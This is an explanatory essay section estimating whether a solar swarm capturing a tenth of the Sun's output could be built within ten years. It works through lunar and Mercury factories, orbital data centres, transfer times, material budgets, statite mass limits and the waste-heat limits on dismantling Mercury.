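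In 2025, a group led by Felix Lang at the University of Potsdam melted simulated moondust into glass and built perovskite solar cells on it. The perovskite would still have to come from Earth, but the layer is so thin that the group expected making the glass on the Moon to cut the launched mass by about 99 percent.

These experiments show that the chemistry works, but not that it works unattended on the Moon or that the same soil can supply the furnaces and coating machines. The closest test on another planet was MOXIE, an instrument on NASA's Perseverance rover that made 122 grams of oxygen from Martian air between 2021 and 2023. By comparison, the NASA factory design calls for 100 tonnes of machinery a year.

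Conditions on the Moon would make the work harder. Jaret Matthews, whose company Astrolab builds lunar rovers, told Gerut that the dust is jagged and electrically charged, so it sticks to solar panels and makes them less effective. One side of a machine can be above the boiling point of water while another is at −180°C. Nights last two weeks, so a factory needs nuclear power, a lot of energy storage, or power from elsewhere. Mercury has similar problems, and its nights last 88 days.

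### Plans for computers in orbit

Several companies plan to put data centres in orbit, where solar panels receive almost constant sunlight. SpaceX has asked the US Federal Communications Commission for permission to launch up to a million data-centre satellites (Via Satellite, 2026). The first model would supply 120 kilowatts continuously, a little less than one rack of current Nvidia chips uses, according to The Decoder's *SpaceX wants to put data centers in orbit* (2026). SpaceX wants its Texas factory to produce the satellites in quantity by the end of 2027, and its prospectus gives 2028 as the earliest deployment date.

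Tesla, Musk's car and robot company, has joined SpaceX in Terafab, a project to make a trillion watts' worth of processors a year. Musk says that is 50 times the world's present production of advanced chips, according to *SpaceX offers details on orbital data center satellites*. Google's Project Suncatcher would fly satellites with its own AI chips. Google estimates that matching one large data centre on the ground would take about 10,000 of them, flying a few hundred metres apart, and that launch costs would have to fall to about $200 per kilogram. Blue Origin is also working on orbital computing, though Bezos expects that data centres on the ground could stay cheaper for up to 20 years.

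Less has been done in orbit than these plans might suggest. In June 2026, *Elon Musk wants to put 1 million AI satellites in space* described orbital data centres as "mostly notional". Forethought's *Will We Really Put Data Centers in Space?* (2026) notes that a Chinese project has launched 12 computing satellites and run one of Alibaba's language models on them.

Forethought finds that the business case for orbital data centres depends mostly on launch costs. In May 2026 it put these at about $1,500 per kilogram and estimated that the data centres would break even at around $100. Starship could reach that price if SpaceX reused each vehicle about ten times. A common objection is that the chips would be hard to cool, since in a vacuum they can lose heat only by radiating it. Ariel Ekblaw, who co-founded the company Rendezvous Robotics, compares the servers to "little volcanoes" in Axios'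 *How data centers in space could become a reality* (2026). Forethought thinks light carbon-fibre radiators could solve this cheaply, though nobody has deployed them on the scale required. Without transformative AI, it doesn't expect orbit to hold a meaningful share of computing before 2030.

Even if SpaceX launched all one million satellites, they would supply 120 billion watts, about 0.6 percent of what the world uses now. The target of one-tenth of the Sun's output is 300 trillion times larger. Satellites made in factories on Earth can't reach that target because they don't build more satellites. They could still help a swarm by giving companies a reason to develop cheaper rockets, lighter solar arrays and chips that survive radiation.

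### The lunar factory and its launcher

SpaceX also plans a factory on the Moon, which is much closer to what a swarm requires. Robots would extract aluminium, titanium and silicon from the soil and build AI satellites, and a mass driver would launch them into space. Jim Cantrell, an early SpaceX executive, expects Tesla's humanoid robots to do most of the work. The chips would come from Earth, so the factory would not be fully self-sufficient.

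None of this exists yet. SpaceX's prospectus, *S-1/A* (2026), defines the mass driver as something "we intend to build". Thubron reports in *Elon Musk wants to launch AI satellites from the Moon* that Musk gave no cost, timeline or engineering plan when he presented the idea to his staff. The Space Review's *Musk's Moon mania* quotes him as saying that a "self-growing city" on the Moon might be possible in less than ten years.

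The mass driver is one of the more believable parts. The physicist Gerard O'Neill proposed one in 1974 and built prototypes with Henry Kolm and students at MIT. David's *Elon Musk wants to put a satellite catapult on the moon* reports that they thought a track several kilometres long could launch 600,000 tonnes a year. Reaching the Moon's escape velocity of 2.4 kilometres per second takes 2.8 megajoules per kilogram, so launching that much each year would need only about 54 million watts at perfect efficiency.

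Thubron writes that satellites would have to withstand 10,000 times the Earth's gravity or more, but the acceleration depends on the length of the launch track. It equals v²/2d, where v is the launch speed and d is the track length. At escape velocity, 10,000 times gravity implies a track only 30 metres long. A 160-metre track would reduce the acceleration to about 1,800 times gravity, and a three-kilometre track would reduce it to about 100, making it far easier to design a folded satellite that could survive the launch.

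Musk claims that lunar factories and a mass driver could add 500 to 1,000 trillion watts of AI satellites every year and harness "a non-trivial percentage of the sun's power". At 100 kilowatts per tonne, this would mean launching at least 5 billion tonnes a year, which would take more than 8,000 of O'Neill's mass drivers. The satellites would add 25 to 50 times the world's current power use every year, but even at the higher rate, it would take 38 billion years to reach a tenth of the Sun's output. To build a swarm within a decade, the lunar factories would have to build more factories as well as satellites.

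### How long the trips take

The route between two orbits that takes the least energy is normally half of an ellipse that touches both, known as a Hohmann transfer. If r₁ and r₂ are the distances of the two orbits from the Sun, in multiples of the Earth's distance, the trip takes

t = ½ × ((r₁ + r₂)/2)^(3/2) years

Mercury's average distance from the Sun is 0.387 AU, so a trip there from the Earth takes 105 days. From the middle of the asteroid belt, at 2.7 AU, a trip to Mercury's distance takes 350 days. Material from Mercury itself travels a much shorter distance. Mercury's year is 88 days, so half an orbit at that distance takes 44 days.

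These times count as part of the lag in the delay equation whenever material must make the trip before it becomes a working collector. The table adds 30 days for making each collector and putting it to work. As in the Mercury model, the project starts with one square kilometre of collector at Mercury's distance, and each collector takes 2.7 days to generate the energy that went into it. The time in the last column is measured from when the first factory starts running.

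| Source of material | Travel | Total lag | Doubling time | Time to a tenth of the Sun's output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mercury, half an orbit | 44 days | 74 days | 21 days | 3.1 years |
| Mercury, full orbit | 88 days | 118 days | 30 days | 4.4 years |
| Earth or Moon | 105 days | 135 days | 33 days | 4.8 years |
| Asteroid belt | 350 days | 380 days | 72 days | 10.7 years |
| Asteroid belt, with mining machines sent from Mercury's distance | 700 days | 730 days | 121 days | 18 years |

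Building the swarm from Mercury would easily take less than a decade, even if inventing the first factory and getting it there took five years. With the same delay, building it from Earth or Moon material would barely finish in time. Using the main asteroid belt would take more than a decade even if the factory were ready on the first day, and much longer if every new mine had to wait for machines from the inner solar system.

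The table leaves out the energy needed to move material between orbits. A shipment from the Moon has to change speed by about 7.5 kilometres per second when it leaves and 9.6 when it arrives. Even with perfect efficiency, this adds about 75 megajoules per kilogram, which nearly doubles the energy in the Mercury model and lengthens the project from 4.8 years to 5.7. These times, like all the results of the delay equation, assume that there are always enough machines to use the available power.

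A long trip delays the project much less if it happens only once. Sending the first factory from the Earth to Mercury adds 105 days, plus up to 116 days of waiting for the planets to line up. But if the material for every new collector comes from the Moon instead of Mercury, the trip delays every round of growth. The lag is then 61 days longer than in the table's first row, and the project takes 1.7 years longer.

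### Faster trips and local production

Faster spacecraft might bring the asteroid belt within reach of a ten-year project, but the extra launch energy limits the time saved. If a launcher in the belt throws material inwards at 25 kilometres per second, the trip takes about 160 days instead of 350, ignoring the Sun's gravity. The launch takes at least 312 megajoules per kilogram, on top of the 90 that the Mercury model allows for everything. With the shorter trip and added energy in the delay equation, the project takes about nine and a half years. At 50 kilometres per second, the trip takes only 80 days, but the minimum launch energy rises to 1,250 megajoules per kilogram and the project takes 11 years.

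So going faster helps only until supplying the extra energy takes longer than the shorter trip saves. Even these figures are optimistic, because they assume perfectly efficient launchers and braking that uses no energy. The asteroid belt could still supply small amounts of scarce elements, since builders could order those a year ahead, but most of the material has to come from somewhere closer.

The best way to avoid the delay is to make almost everything where it will be used. Factories on Mercury could build more factories there, while new collectors started work close to the planet and spread around the Sun later. Factories on the Moon could do the same with collectors nearby, though sunlight there is less than a sixth as strong as at Mercury. Either way, the factories need high closure, meaning that they can make nearly all their own parts. A factory on Mercury that runs out of a part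 from Earth has to wait at least 105 days for the next one, long enough for an industry that doubles every three weeks to grow 32-fold.

### Why control has to be local

Radio signals travel at the speed of light and take 1.3 seconds to reach the Moon, so people on Earth could steer slow machines there directly. Gerut quotes Cantrell's figure of about 10 minutes for a text message to the Moon, but this is wrong. A signal to Mercury takes about 5 to 12 minutes each way, so if a robot there dropped a part, a response from an operator on Earth would reach it about 10 to 24 minutes later. Between Mercury and the asteroid belt, a question and its answer can take more than 50 minutes.

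A factory in space would spend much of its time idle if it had to wait for instructions from Earth after every jam. It therefore needs on-site controllers for ordinary faults and enough AI nearby for unusual ones, which increases the number of chips required.

Longer-term decisions can still come from Earth. If AI workers there find a better furnace design, they could test it first and then send it to every factory on Mercury within minutes. If the factories can make all the parts, they could use the design in their next round of copies without waiting for a shipment.

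## How much material a tenth of the Sun's light requires

Making collectors where they will be used only works if there is enough material there. The mass of a swarm is its area multiplied by its areal density, the mass of a collector per square metre of the area it presents to the Sun. For the one-tenth target this gives

M = d × 4πr² / 10

where d is the areal density and r the distance from the Sun. At Mercury's distance, about 58 million kilometres, a tenth of the full sphere is 4.2 × 10^21 square metres. The areal density is much less certain, and proposed collectors differ in weight by a factor of about 5,000.

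| Collector at Mercury's distance | Mass per square metre | Total mass | Share of Mercury | Compared with asteroids |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Armstrong and Sandberg's iron collector | 3.92 kg | 1.7 × 10^22 kg | 5% | 8 asteroid belts |
| Thin film | 100 g | 4.2 × 10^20 kg | 0.13% | Nearly half of Ceres |
| Statite that reflects light | 1.5 g | 6.4 × 10^18 kg | 0.002% | A quarter of Psyche |
| Statite that absorbs light | 0.8 g | 3.2 × 10^18 kg | 0.001% | A seventh of Psyche |

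Sandberg's *Dyson Sphere FAQ*, an older online guide, gives the mass of the whole asteroid belt as about 2 × 10^21 kilograms. Ceres, the largest asteroid, makes up almost half of that. Psyche, about 220 kilometres across, has a mass of 2.3 × 10^19 kilograms.

We can also express these masses as the depth of a rock layer covering all of Mercury. Absorbing statites would take a layer 14 metres deep, the thin film nearly two kilometres, and the iron collectors 74 kilometres, about twice the thickness of Mercury's crust. These depths assume the builders can use all of the rock, and they would double if half of it were waste.

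### The weight that sunlight can hold up

To find the maximum weight of a statite, we set the push of sunlight on a square metre of the sheet equal to the pull of the Sun's gravity. If the sheet absorbs all the light, the pressure on it is the Sun's output L divided by the area of the sphere and the speed of light c. Gravity pulls it inwards with a force of GMd/r², where M is now the Sun's mass. So

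L / (4πr²c) = GMd / r²

and the distance cancels out, leaving

d = L / (4πcGM) = 0.77 grams per square metre.

A mirror facing the Sun reflects the light and gets twice the push of a sheet that absorbs it, so it can weigh 1.53 grams per square metre. Sandberg gives 0.78 grams for a perfectly reflective sheet, but his formula is for one that absorbs light. The web page *dyson spheres* derives the higher figure and points out the factor of two. The lower figure is the safer guide for a swarm, because a mirror that squarely faces the Sun collects no energy, and one tilted to aim light at a power station loses some of its outward push.

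Aluminium foil at the lower limit would be about 0.28 micrometres thick, roughly a fiftieth of the thickness of kitchen foil. The astronomer Andrew Blain doubts that anything so thin could work. In *Did WISE detect Dyson Spheres/Structures around Gaia–2MASS-selected stars?* (2024), he argues that an absorber has to be at least a few wavelengths of light thick, and he takes 10 micrometres as the absolute minimum. He expects real collectors to need a few millimetres. Even 10 micrometres of a material as dense as water would weigh 13 times as much per square metre as an absorbing statite can.

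Blain's minimum is too strict for the layer that captures the light. The perovskite layers in the one-year panel described earlier are half a micrometre thick and absorb nearly all the light they can use, and a mirror can be even thinner. His argument is stronger for getting rid of heat, because a hot collector radiates at much longer wavelengths than sunlight, and many very thin films radiate poorly at those wavelengths unless they have a suitable coating.

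The weight limit includes everything the sheet has to carry, which is the bigger difficulty. The two perovskite layers alone weigh 4.8 grams per square metre, six times the limit. Near Mercury, a square metre that turned a quarter of its light into electricity would produce about 2,300 watts. A complete power station at the weight limit would therefore have to produce 3 million watts per kilogram, compared with 5,000 to 10,000 for a good aircraft turbine.

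Statites are therefore much more plausible as mirrors that send light to heavier power stations in orbit. But a station at Mercury's distance orbits at 48 kilometres per second while the statites hover, so each mirror would have to keep switching from one station to the next. Foil mirrors could instead orbit alongside the stations, which would allow them to weigh more than statites.

### Closer collectors are smaller but hotter

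Sunlight gets stronger closer to the Sun, so the builders can save material by moving inwards. Halving the distance cuts the required area to a quarter. But the collectors also get hotter. A flat black sheet that faces the Sun and radiates from both sides reaches a temperature of

T = (S / (2 × 5.67 × 10^−8))^(1/4)

where S is the sunlight in watts per square metre and T is in kelvin. This works out to 331 kelvin at the Earth's distance, and the temperature rises with the inverse square root of the distance.

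| Distance (Earth = 1) | Sunlight (watts per square metre) | Area for a tenth of the Sun's output (square metres) | Mass at 100 g per square metre | Temperature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,360 | 2.8 × 10^22 | 2.8 × 10^21 kg | 331 K (58°C) |
| 0.39 (Mercury) | 9,100 | 4.2 × 10^21 | 4.2 × 10^20 kg | 532 K (259°C) |
| 0.2 | 34,000 | 1.1 × 10^21 | 1.1 × 10^20 kg | 740 K (467°C) |
| 0.1 | 136,000 | 2.8 × 10^20 | 2.8 × 10^19 kg | 1,047 K (774°C) |

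A swarm at a tenth of the Earth's distance from the Sun needs only a hundredth as much material as one at the Earth's distance, but a black sheet there would be hotter than the melting point of aluminium. Blain takes about 1,000 kelvin as the highest temperature a structure could withstand.

A mirror can get hotter than a black sheet even though it absorbs less light, because shiny metal also radiates heat badly. Suppose an aluminium mirror near Mercury absorbs a tenth of the light, and each side radiates only a twentieth as well as a black surface. It then reaches 633 kelvin, about 100 degrees hotter than the black sheet. Blackening the back lowers this to about 350 kelvin, but even a thin coating adds weight, and a statite can carry very little extra.

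### Solar cells or heat engines

A silicon solar cell loses about 0.4 percent of its output for each degree Celsius above room temperature, so at 259°C it would lose more than nine-tenths. This is a rough extrapolation, since the loss isn't perfectly linear, but ordinary silicon cells near Mercury would be almost useless without cooling. Gallium arsenide loses output about half as fast, but gallium and arsenic are far rarer than silicon.

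Cooling the cells would cancel most of the gain from moving closer to the Sun. A surface at a given temperature radiates the same amount of heat at any distance. To hold silicon panels near Mercury at 58°C, the builders would therefore need a radiating surface 6.7 times the area of the panels, about as much as a swarm at the Earth's distance has.

The most detailed work on a swarm of solar cells, *The photovoltaic Dyson sphere* (Peters, 2025), places it much further out, at 2.13 times the Earth's distance from the Sun. Peters calculated that a partial sphere there would generate 1.56 × 10^25 watts of electricity, or 4 percent of the Sun's output, and use 1.3 × 10^23 kilograms of silicon. He chose this distance largely because of the effect on the Earth's climate. He told pv magazine that a project of this size is "absurd and comical" today.

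His sphere covers 22 percent of the sky as seen from the Sun, so it intercepts more than twice the one-tenth target. Its silicon averages 0.46 kilograms per square metre, a layer 0.2 millimetres thick, similar to the wafers in today's panels. The total is roughly the amount of silicon in Mars. If the cells could work at Mercury's distance from the Sun, a swarm there with panels of the same thickness would need only 2 × 10^21 kilograms, about the mass of the asteroid belt, to capture a tenth of the Sun's output.

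Peters also finds that a complete sphere at the Earth's distance from the Sun would reach about 400 kelvin, even with a black outer coating on its cells, which limits the best cells to 25 percent efficiency. A complete sphere is hotter than the single sheet in the table because its inner surface faces the rest of the hot sphere, so heat escapes only through gaps or from the outer surface. In a one-tenth swarm, both sides of each collector mostly face open space.

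Thermodynamics allows much higher efficiencies than these. *Application of the Thermodynamics of Radiation to Dyson Spheres as Work Extractors* (2023) gives about 95 percent for a sphere at 300 kelvin around a star at 6,000 kelvin, and *Dyson Spheres* (2020), a review, puts the upper bound for an infinitely large sphere at 99.9 percent. But cooler spheres need far more material. Halving the share of energy wasted requires halving the sphere's temperature, which takes four times the radius and 16 times the area. According to the 2023 paper, builders who care about mass would therefore probably accept fairly warm spheres with efficiencies of tens of percent. The case for warm spheres is even stronger for a ten-year project, which has little time to make extra collectors for a small gain in efficiency.

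Heat engines suit high temperatures better. Mirrors concentrate sunlight on an absorber, which heats a fluid or gas that drives a generator, and a radiator releases the remaining heat. At Mercury's distance, sunlight concentrated 130-fold can heat an absorber to 1,200 kelvin, with the absorber radiating away only a tenth of the energy it receives. The mirrors can be metal foil because only the much smaller absorbers and engines have to withstand the heat.

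Sandberg has moved towards this kind of design since he and Armstrong wrote the Mercury paper. In an online discussion of the paper, he wrote that he now prefers heat engines, which use the whole spectrum of sunlight, and lightweight foil statites instead of heavier collectors. He said the heat engines make the efficiency easier to analyse but don't change the results much, while the foils reduce the material needed by orders of magnitude. The builders could then use only the largest asteroids instead of Mercury.

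Armstrong and Sandberg already allowed for such a design. They describe large, light mirrors that concentrate sunlight on heat engines, possibly combined with solar cells. The reflecting surface would most likely be a film about a micrometre thick on a network of stiff struts. A micrometre of iron weighs about 8 grams per square metre, so nearly all of their 3.92 kilograms per square metre is for supports. The other half of Mercury's mass is available for engines and solar cells, or goes to waste.

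### Which elements run out

Even a lightweight panel can be impossible to make in sufficient numbers if it needs a rare element. The one-year perovskite panel contains roughly 3.6 grams of iodine, half a gram of tin and an eighth of a gram of caesium per square metre. The table compares the amount of each element the swarm would need with the amount Mercury would contain if it had the same share of these elements as the most primitive meteorites. The silicon figures are for a cell 10 micrometres thick and use the composition of Mercury's crust for all the planet's rock.

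| Element | Needed for the swarm | Contained in all of Mercury |
|---|---|---|
| Caesium | 5 × 10^17 kg | 7 × 10^16 kg |
| Tin | 2 × 10^18 kg | 6 × 10^17 kg |
| Iodine | 1.5 × 10^19 kg | 1.5 × 10^17 kg |
| Silicon | 1 × 10^20 kg | 3 × 10^22 kg |

Even if the builders recovered every atom of iodine in Mercury, they would have only about a hundredth of what they needed, so a swarm has to use a different kind of solar cell or no cells at all. The plastic would also require about 4 × 10^19 kilograms of hydrogen, a quarter of the amount in the Earth's oceans, and Mercury has very little.

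Common elements are plentiful enough, but some are in inconvenient places. Mercury is about 70 percent metal, mostly iron, which is why Armstrong and Sandberg chose iron for their collectors. But most of the iron is in the core. According to figures Smith collected, the crust is 29 percent silicon, 10 percent magnesium, 7 percent aluminium and only 1 percent iron. All the iron in the crust would be enough for about half a percent of the iron collectors in the first table. Armstrong and Sandberg acknowledge that the first collectors might have to contain less iron.

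Aluminium is a better choice for the first mirrors, but making the 100-gram film from pure aluminium would require processing the top 27 kilometres of Mercury. About four kilometres would be enough if the builders could use silicon, magnesium and aluminium in the proportions found in the crust. A good design for a ten-year project would therefore use these elements in roughly those proportions, even if a different metal made a slightly better mirror.

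### Smith's swarm around Mars

Smith's proposal to supply the Earth with energy from mirrors around Mars shows how much a more conventional collector might weigh. He prefers Mars to Mercury, his second choice, because Mercury is hot and difficult to reach. He rejects solar cells in orbit because they are complicated to make on Mars. Purifying silicon takes carbon, which is scarce there outside the atmosphere, and the cells usually need boron and phosphorus, which are scarce too.

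Each of Smith's satellites has a folding mirror 20 metres across that collects light from 314 square metres and sends it to a ground station on Mars, where solar cells or heat engines turn 21 percent of it into electricity. Transmitters on Mars beam the power to satellites around the Earth, which relay it to the Earth's surface. At best, 2.77 percent of the light the mirrors intercept arrives as usable power.

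Each satellite in Smith's design weighs about 290 kilograms, of which the mirrors account for 90. Smith bases the other 200 on an existing Korean satellite, with its control, cooling and communications equipment. The whole satellite has an areal density of 0.92 kilograms per square metre, three times that of the mirror alone. Smith states an average mirror thickness of 5 centimetres, but his mirror mass corresponds to metal about 0.05 millimetres thick. At the stated thickness, the mirror would be about a thousand times heavier.

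The whole swarm of 5.5 billion satellites would weigh 1.6 billion tonnes, which is less than the world's yearly steel production. It may need only 3.6 billion satellites, because Smith uses the wrong distance for Mars. He puts it at 1.88 times the Earth's distance from the Sun, but 1.88 is the length of the Martian year in Earth years. The correct distance is 1.52, where sunlight is about 50 percent stronger than at 1.88.

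Smith expects robots to prepare the site for about four years before construction starts. In his model, a single mass driver that launches one satellite every five seconds can't finish the swarm within 125 years. If the builders add one mass driver a year, they finish in 47 years when 90 percent of the swarm's power goes back into construction, in 60 years with 70 percent, and in 83 years with 50 percent. His estimate of about fifty years is the 47-year case plus the preparation.

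These times are almost exactly inversely proportional to the share of power reinvested, so energy seems to limit how fast the swarm grows. Smith assumes that each satellite takes 10^12 joules to make, including the growth of the factories. At his assumed efficiencies, a satellite supplies about 18 kilowatts of electricity on Mars and takes 1.8 years to generate the energy used to make it. A collector in the Mercury model takes 2.7 days. The fifty-year estimate therefore results from weak sunlight, poor efficiency and a cautious guess about the energy needed per satellite, and it isn't evidence that a swarm near Mercury would take as long.

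### What the film leaves out

Most of the low figures for material cover only a film or a mirror, but a working swarm also needs supports, radiators and machines that convert and transmit power. If the lightest collectors worked as complete power stations without these additions, nobody would need to dismantle a planet to build the swarm.

Supports already add a lot of mass to small spacecraft. The Japanese solar sail IKAROS, which flew in 2010, used a plastic film 7.5 micrometres thick that weighed about 10 grams per square metre. The whole spacecraft weighed around 1.6 kilograms per square metre of sail, or 160 times as much. Larger sails can weigh less per square metre because one set of electronics serves more film. Spinning can also save mass by holding a sail flat without struts. Still, a collector that weighs only a few grams per square metre in total would be far lighter for its area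 than anything that has flown.

The mass of the radiators depends on their temperature. An ideal heat engine with a fixed hot end needs the least radiator area per unit of power when the radiator runs at three-quarters of the absorber's temperature. With the absorber at 1,200 kelvin, the radiator runs at 900 kelvin and the engine turns a quarter of the heat into useful work. Radiating the rest takes 3.9 × 10^20 square metres of radiator, or 9 percent of the mirror area. At one kilogram per square metre, which is light for a radiator today, the radiators weigh as much as the whole 100-gram film swarm and 60 times as much as the reflecting statites.

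Power equipment could weigh even more. A swarm that captures a tenth of the Sun's light and turns a quarter of it into electricity would produce 9.5 × 10^24 watts. The table shows the total weight of its generators, converters and transmitters.

| Equipment per kilowatt of electricity | Total mass | Roughly equal to |
|---|---|---|
| 10 g | 9.5 × 10^19 kg | A third of the asteroid Vesta |
| 100 g | 9.5 × 10^20 kg | Ceres |
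| 1 kg | 9.5 × 10^21 kg | 5 asteroid belts, or 3% of Mercury |
| 10 kg | 9.5 × 10^22 kg | 29% of Mercury |

The last row matches the 100 kilowatts per tonne that Musk plans for his AI satellites. This comparison is somewhat unfair, because those satellites also carry the computers that use the power, and near Mercury their solar arrays could be much smaller. The 100-gram row is closer to what the best turbines weigh today. The converters in the one-year panel's power system would weigh about 150 grams per kilowatt at full load, not counting generators or transmitters.

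For collectors at Mercury's distance from the Sun, the whole asteroid belt would provide about 480 grams of material per square metre, or 210 grams per kilowatt of electricity. That has to cover the mirrors, supports, radiators and power equipment, along with any waste from refining. Sandberg's claim that the largest asteroids are enough is therefore plausible. But the power equipment, which is a harder problem than the foil, would have to be at least as light as the best we have now, made from common elements and able to run unattended.

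Even if a swarm were light enough to build from the asteroid belt, its material might still have to come from Mercury, because shipping it from the belt takes too long for a ten-year schedule. At 480 grams per square metre, the swarm would use 0.6 percent of Mercury's mass, equal to the top nine kilometres of rock, or the top 18 kilometres if half the rock is waste. The builders could leave the core alone, but they would still have to dig up the entire surface and launch about 2 billion billion tonnes.

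## The energy and waste heat of taking a planet apart

The Sun gives off enough energy in minutes to launch 2 billion billion tonnes of rock from Mercury. The difficulty is that the work also produces heat, and a planet can lose heat only as fast as its surface radiates it.

### Minutes of sunlight

An object has to leave Mercury at 4.25 kilometres per second to escape its gravity, which takes 9 megajoules per kilogram. An electric kettle uses about that much in an hour. Taking the whole planet apart requires an average of only about 5.5 megajoules per kilogram, because gravity weakens as the planet shrinks. Armstrong and Sandberg put the total at 1.80 × 10^30 joules, which the Sun radiates in 79 minutes.

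*What kinds of grand futures are there?*, a page from Sandberg's blog, treats the time a star needs to supply the energy for dismantling a planet as a strict lower bound on construction time. It puts this bound on the order of days for rocky planets, and at about a week for the Earth.

A swarm that captures a tenth of the Sun's output needs only a small part of Mercury. The swarm would weigh about 2 × 10^21 kilograms at 480 grams per square metre of collector, the heaviest design that the asteroid belt could supply. Lifting that much off Mercury takes as much energy as the Sun emits in 48 seconds. The Mercury model's figure of 90 megajoules per kilogram, which includes refining and losses, raises the total to eight minutes of the Sun's output.

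### How much heat Mercury can radiate

Mercury has almost no air to carry heat away, so it cools only by radiating. The Stefan–Boltzmann law gives the power that a black surface radiates as

P = σAT⁴

where A is the surface area, T the temperature in kelvin and σ a constant, 5.67 × 10^−8 watts per square metre per kelvin to the fourth power. Doubling the temperature multiplies the radiated power by 16. Read the other way, the law gives the temperature that Mercury must reach to get rid of a given amount of heat.

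*Disassembling Mercury at High Temperature* applies the law to the Mercury model. If all of the Sun's power went to Mercury and turned into heat there, the surface would have to reach about 97,000 kelvin. Mercury never receives that much power in the model, but even the roughly 10^24 watts it receives in the last year or so, one four-hundredth of the Sun's output, implies a temperature of over 20,000 kelvin. Iron and rock boil at around 3,000 kelvin, and tantalum hafnium carbide, the most heat-resistant material the essay mentions, melts at about 4,000.

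The essay then estimates how long the work would take at temperatures that machines might survive. It assumes that lifting the material produces as much heat as useful work, so Mercury has to radiate 1.80 × 10^30 joules in all. The table gives the results, assuming that Mercury keeps its full surface area throughout.

| Surface temperature | Heat radiated (watts) | Time to take Mercury apart |
|---|---|---|
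| 1,000 K | 4.2 × 10^18 | 13,500 years |
| 2,000 K | 6.8 × 10^19 | 840 years |
| 3,000 K | 3.4 × 10^20 | 170 years |
| 4,000 K | 1.1 × 10^21 | 53 years |

The published schedule for taking Mercury apart is 31 years. That is optimistic, because the model uses 90 megajoules per kilogram and most of that energy ends up as heat on the planet. If the surface radiated this heat away at 1,000 kelvin, the job would take over 200,000 years.

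This objection is older than Armstrong and Sandberg's Mercury paper. In 1999, Robert Bradbury claimed on a futurists' mailing list that a swarm could dismantle Mercury in about 11 days by beaming power back to it. He conceded that the delivered power might at some point exceed "any possible cooling technologies" (Bradbury 1999, *SPACE*). Leitl replied that this was "a very stringent constraint indeed" and that Bradbury was either glossing over it or had numbers he hadn't shared (Leitl 1999, *SPACE*). In their paper, Armstrong and Sandberg mention cooling only as a worry about the planet's core.

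### What ten years at 1,000 kelvin allows

A swarm doesn't require the whole planet, so the times in the table don't show whether Mercury could supply one within a decade. If Mercury's surface stayed at 1,000 kelvin, hot enough to glow red, the planet would radiate about 4.2 × 10^18 watts, over 200,000 times the power humanity uses now. Over ten years, it would radiate 1.3 × 10^27 joules.

If every kilogram lifted leaves 90 megajoules of heat behind, the builders can lift 1.5 × 10^19 kilograms in that time. The one-tenth target requires 4.2 × 10^21 square metres of collector at Mercury's distance from the Sun. To meet the deadline, the collectors can weigh no more than 3.5 grams per square metre.

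If each kilogram leaves only 9 megajoules of heat, the limit rises to 35 grams. The next table gives both limits for several temperatures. All of these limits halve if half of the rock is waste.

| Surface temperature | Heaviest collector at 90 MJ of heat per kg | Heaviest collector at 9 MJ of heat per kg |
|---|---|---|
| 700 K | 0.9 g per square metre | 9 g per square metre |
| 1,000 K | 3.5 g | 35 g |
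| 1,500 K | 18 g | 180 g |
| 2,000 K | 57 g | 570 g |

Only the lightest foils weigh less than 3.5 grams per square metre, and the 100-gram film exceeds even the 35-gram limit. For metal made on the planet, the limit is probably between the two columns. A modern smelter uses around 50 megajoules of electricity per kilogram of aluminium, but about 30 of those leave with the metal as chemical energy. The other 20 stay behind as heat, and an inefficient launch adds 9, so the limit would be about 11 grams per square metre.

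A surface at 1,000 kelvin is also too hot for ordinary silicon electronics, which fails well below 500 kelvin. Even at 500 kelvin, Mercury would radiate only 2.7 × 10^17 watts. More than half of that would be heat from absorbed sunlight, and only the rest would be available for the builders' waste heat. They could then work at about a fortieth of the rate possible at 1,000 kelvin.

### Where the exponential curve becomes a straight line

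Waste heat becomes a constraint late in the project. An industry that doubles at a steady pace does half of its total work, and so produces half of its heat, during the last doubling. Early on, Mercury has far more radiating surface than the builders need.

In the Mercury model with its five-year lag, the delay equation shows delivered power reaching the 1,000-kelvin limit after about 23 years, close to the essay's estimate of two decades. By then the machines have lifted only four millionths of the planet. After that, more collectors don't speed up the work, because using their power on Mercury would heat it past the limit, so the mass in space grows by the same amount every year.

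With a one-month lag, the delay equation reached the one-tenth target in 1.7 years. When waste heat limits the work, at 1,000 kelvin and 90 megajoules per kilogram, lifting enough rock for the same half-millimetre iron collectors takes about 22,000 years.

Lighter collectors reduce the waste heat, but not enough for a ten-year schedule. Even with the 100-gram film, doubling the swarm every 89 days to meet that schedule would eventually heat Mercury to about 5,300 kelvin, nearly as hot as the surface of the Sun. To keep the planet at 1,000 kelvin, the builders would have to stop growing the swarm exponentially at one eight-hundredth of its final size, almost ten doublings before the end. Building the rest at a constant rate would take about 280 years, compared with a little over two years if exponential growth had continued.

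### The dispute over concentrating power on Mercury

In an online discussion of the Mercury paper, one commenter argued that the plan fails even earlier, because nobody could deliver that much power to Mercury. He thought the plan used huge mirrors to focus sunlight on the planet. No arrangement of mirrors or lenses can make a spot brighter than the light source. If one could, the spot would become hotter than the Sun, and a heat engine running between the two would produce free energy.

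The commenter used this rule to calculate the most power that mirrors could deliver, which is the Sun's output multiplied by the square of the ratio of Mercury's radius to the Sun's. He took the Sun's radius to be half a million times Mercury's and got about 10^15 watts, a billionth of the 10^24 watts the plan requires.

His formula is right, but the Sun's radius is only 285 times Mercury's, so the limit is about 5 × 10^21 watts. The Sun's surface gives off 63 million watts per square metre, and multiplying that by Mercury's surface area of 7.5 × 10^13 square metres gives the same answer. At the limit, mirrors fill Mercury's whole sky with images of the Sun, and the planet reaches the Sun's surface temperature of about 5,800 kelvin. Mirrors alone could therefore deliver only about 1/200 of the power the plan needs.

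Sandberg replied that he and Armstrong had assumed collectors that turn sunlight into electricity, not mirrors. The collectors might send the power to Mercury as microwaves, which antennas there would turn back into electricity. The commenter answered that the second law of thermodynamics rules out any such scheme, whatever equipment it uses.

He was wrong on this point. The second law forbids moving heat from a cold body to a hotter one only when nothing else changes. Here, the collectors turn a third of the sunlight into electricity and radiate the rest into cold space as low-temperature heat, which increases total entropy. The entropy of radiation is proportional to its energy divided by its temperature, so collectors radiating at about 500 kelvin release nearly eight times as much entropy as the sunlight brought. Electricity carries essentially no entropy, so it can heat a target to any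 temperature. Another commenter pointed out that laboratories have created temperatures far above the Sun's and could have run those experiments on solar panels.

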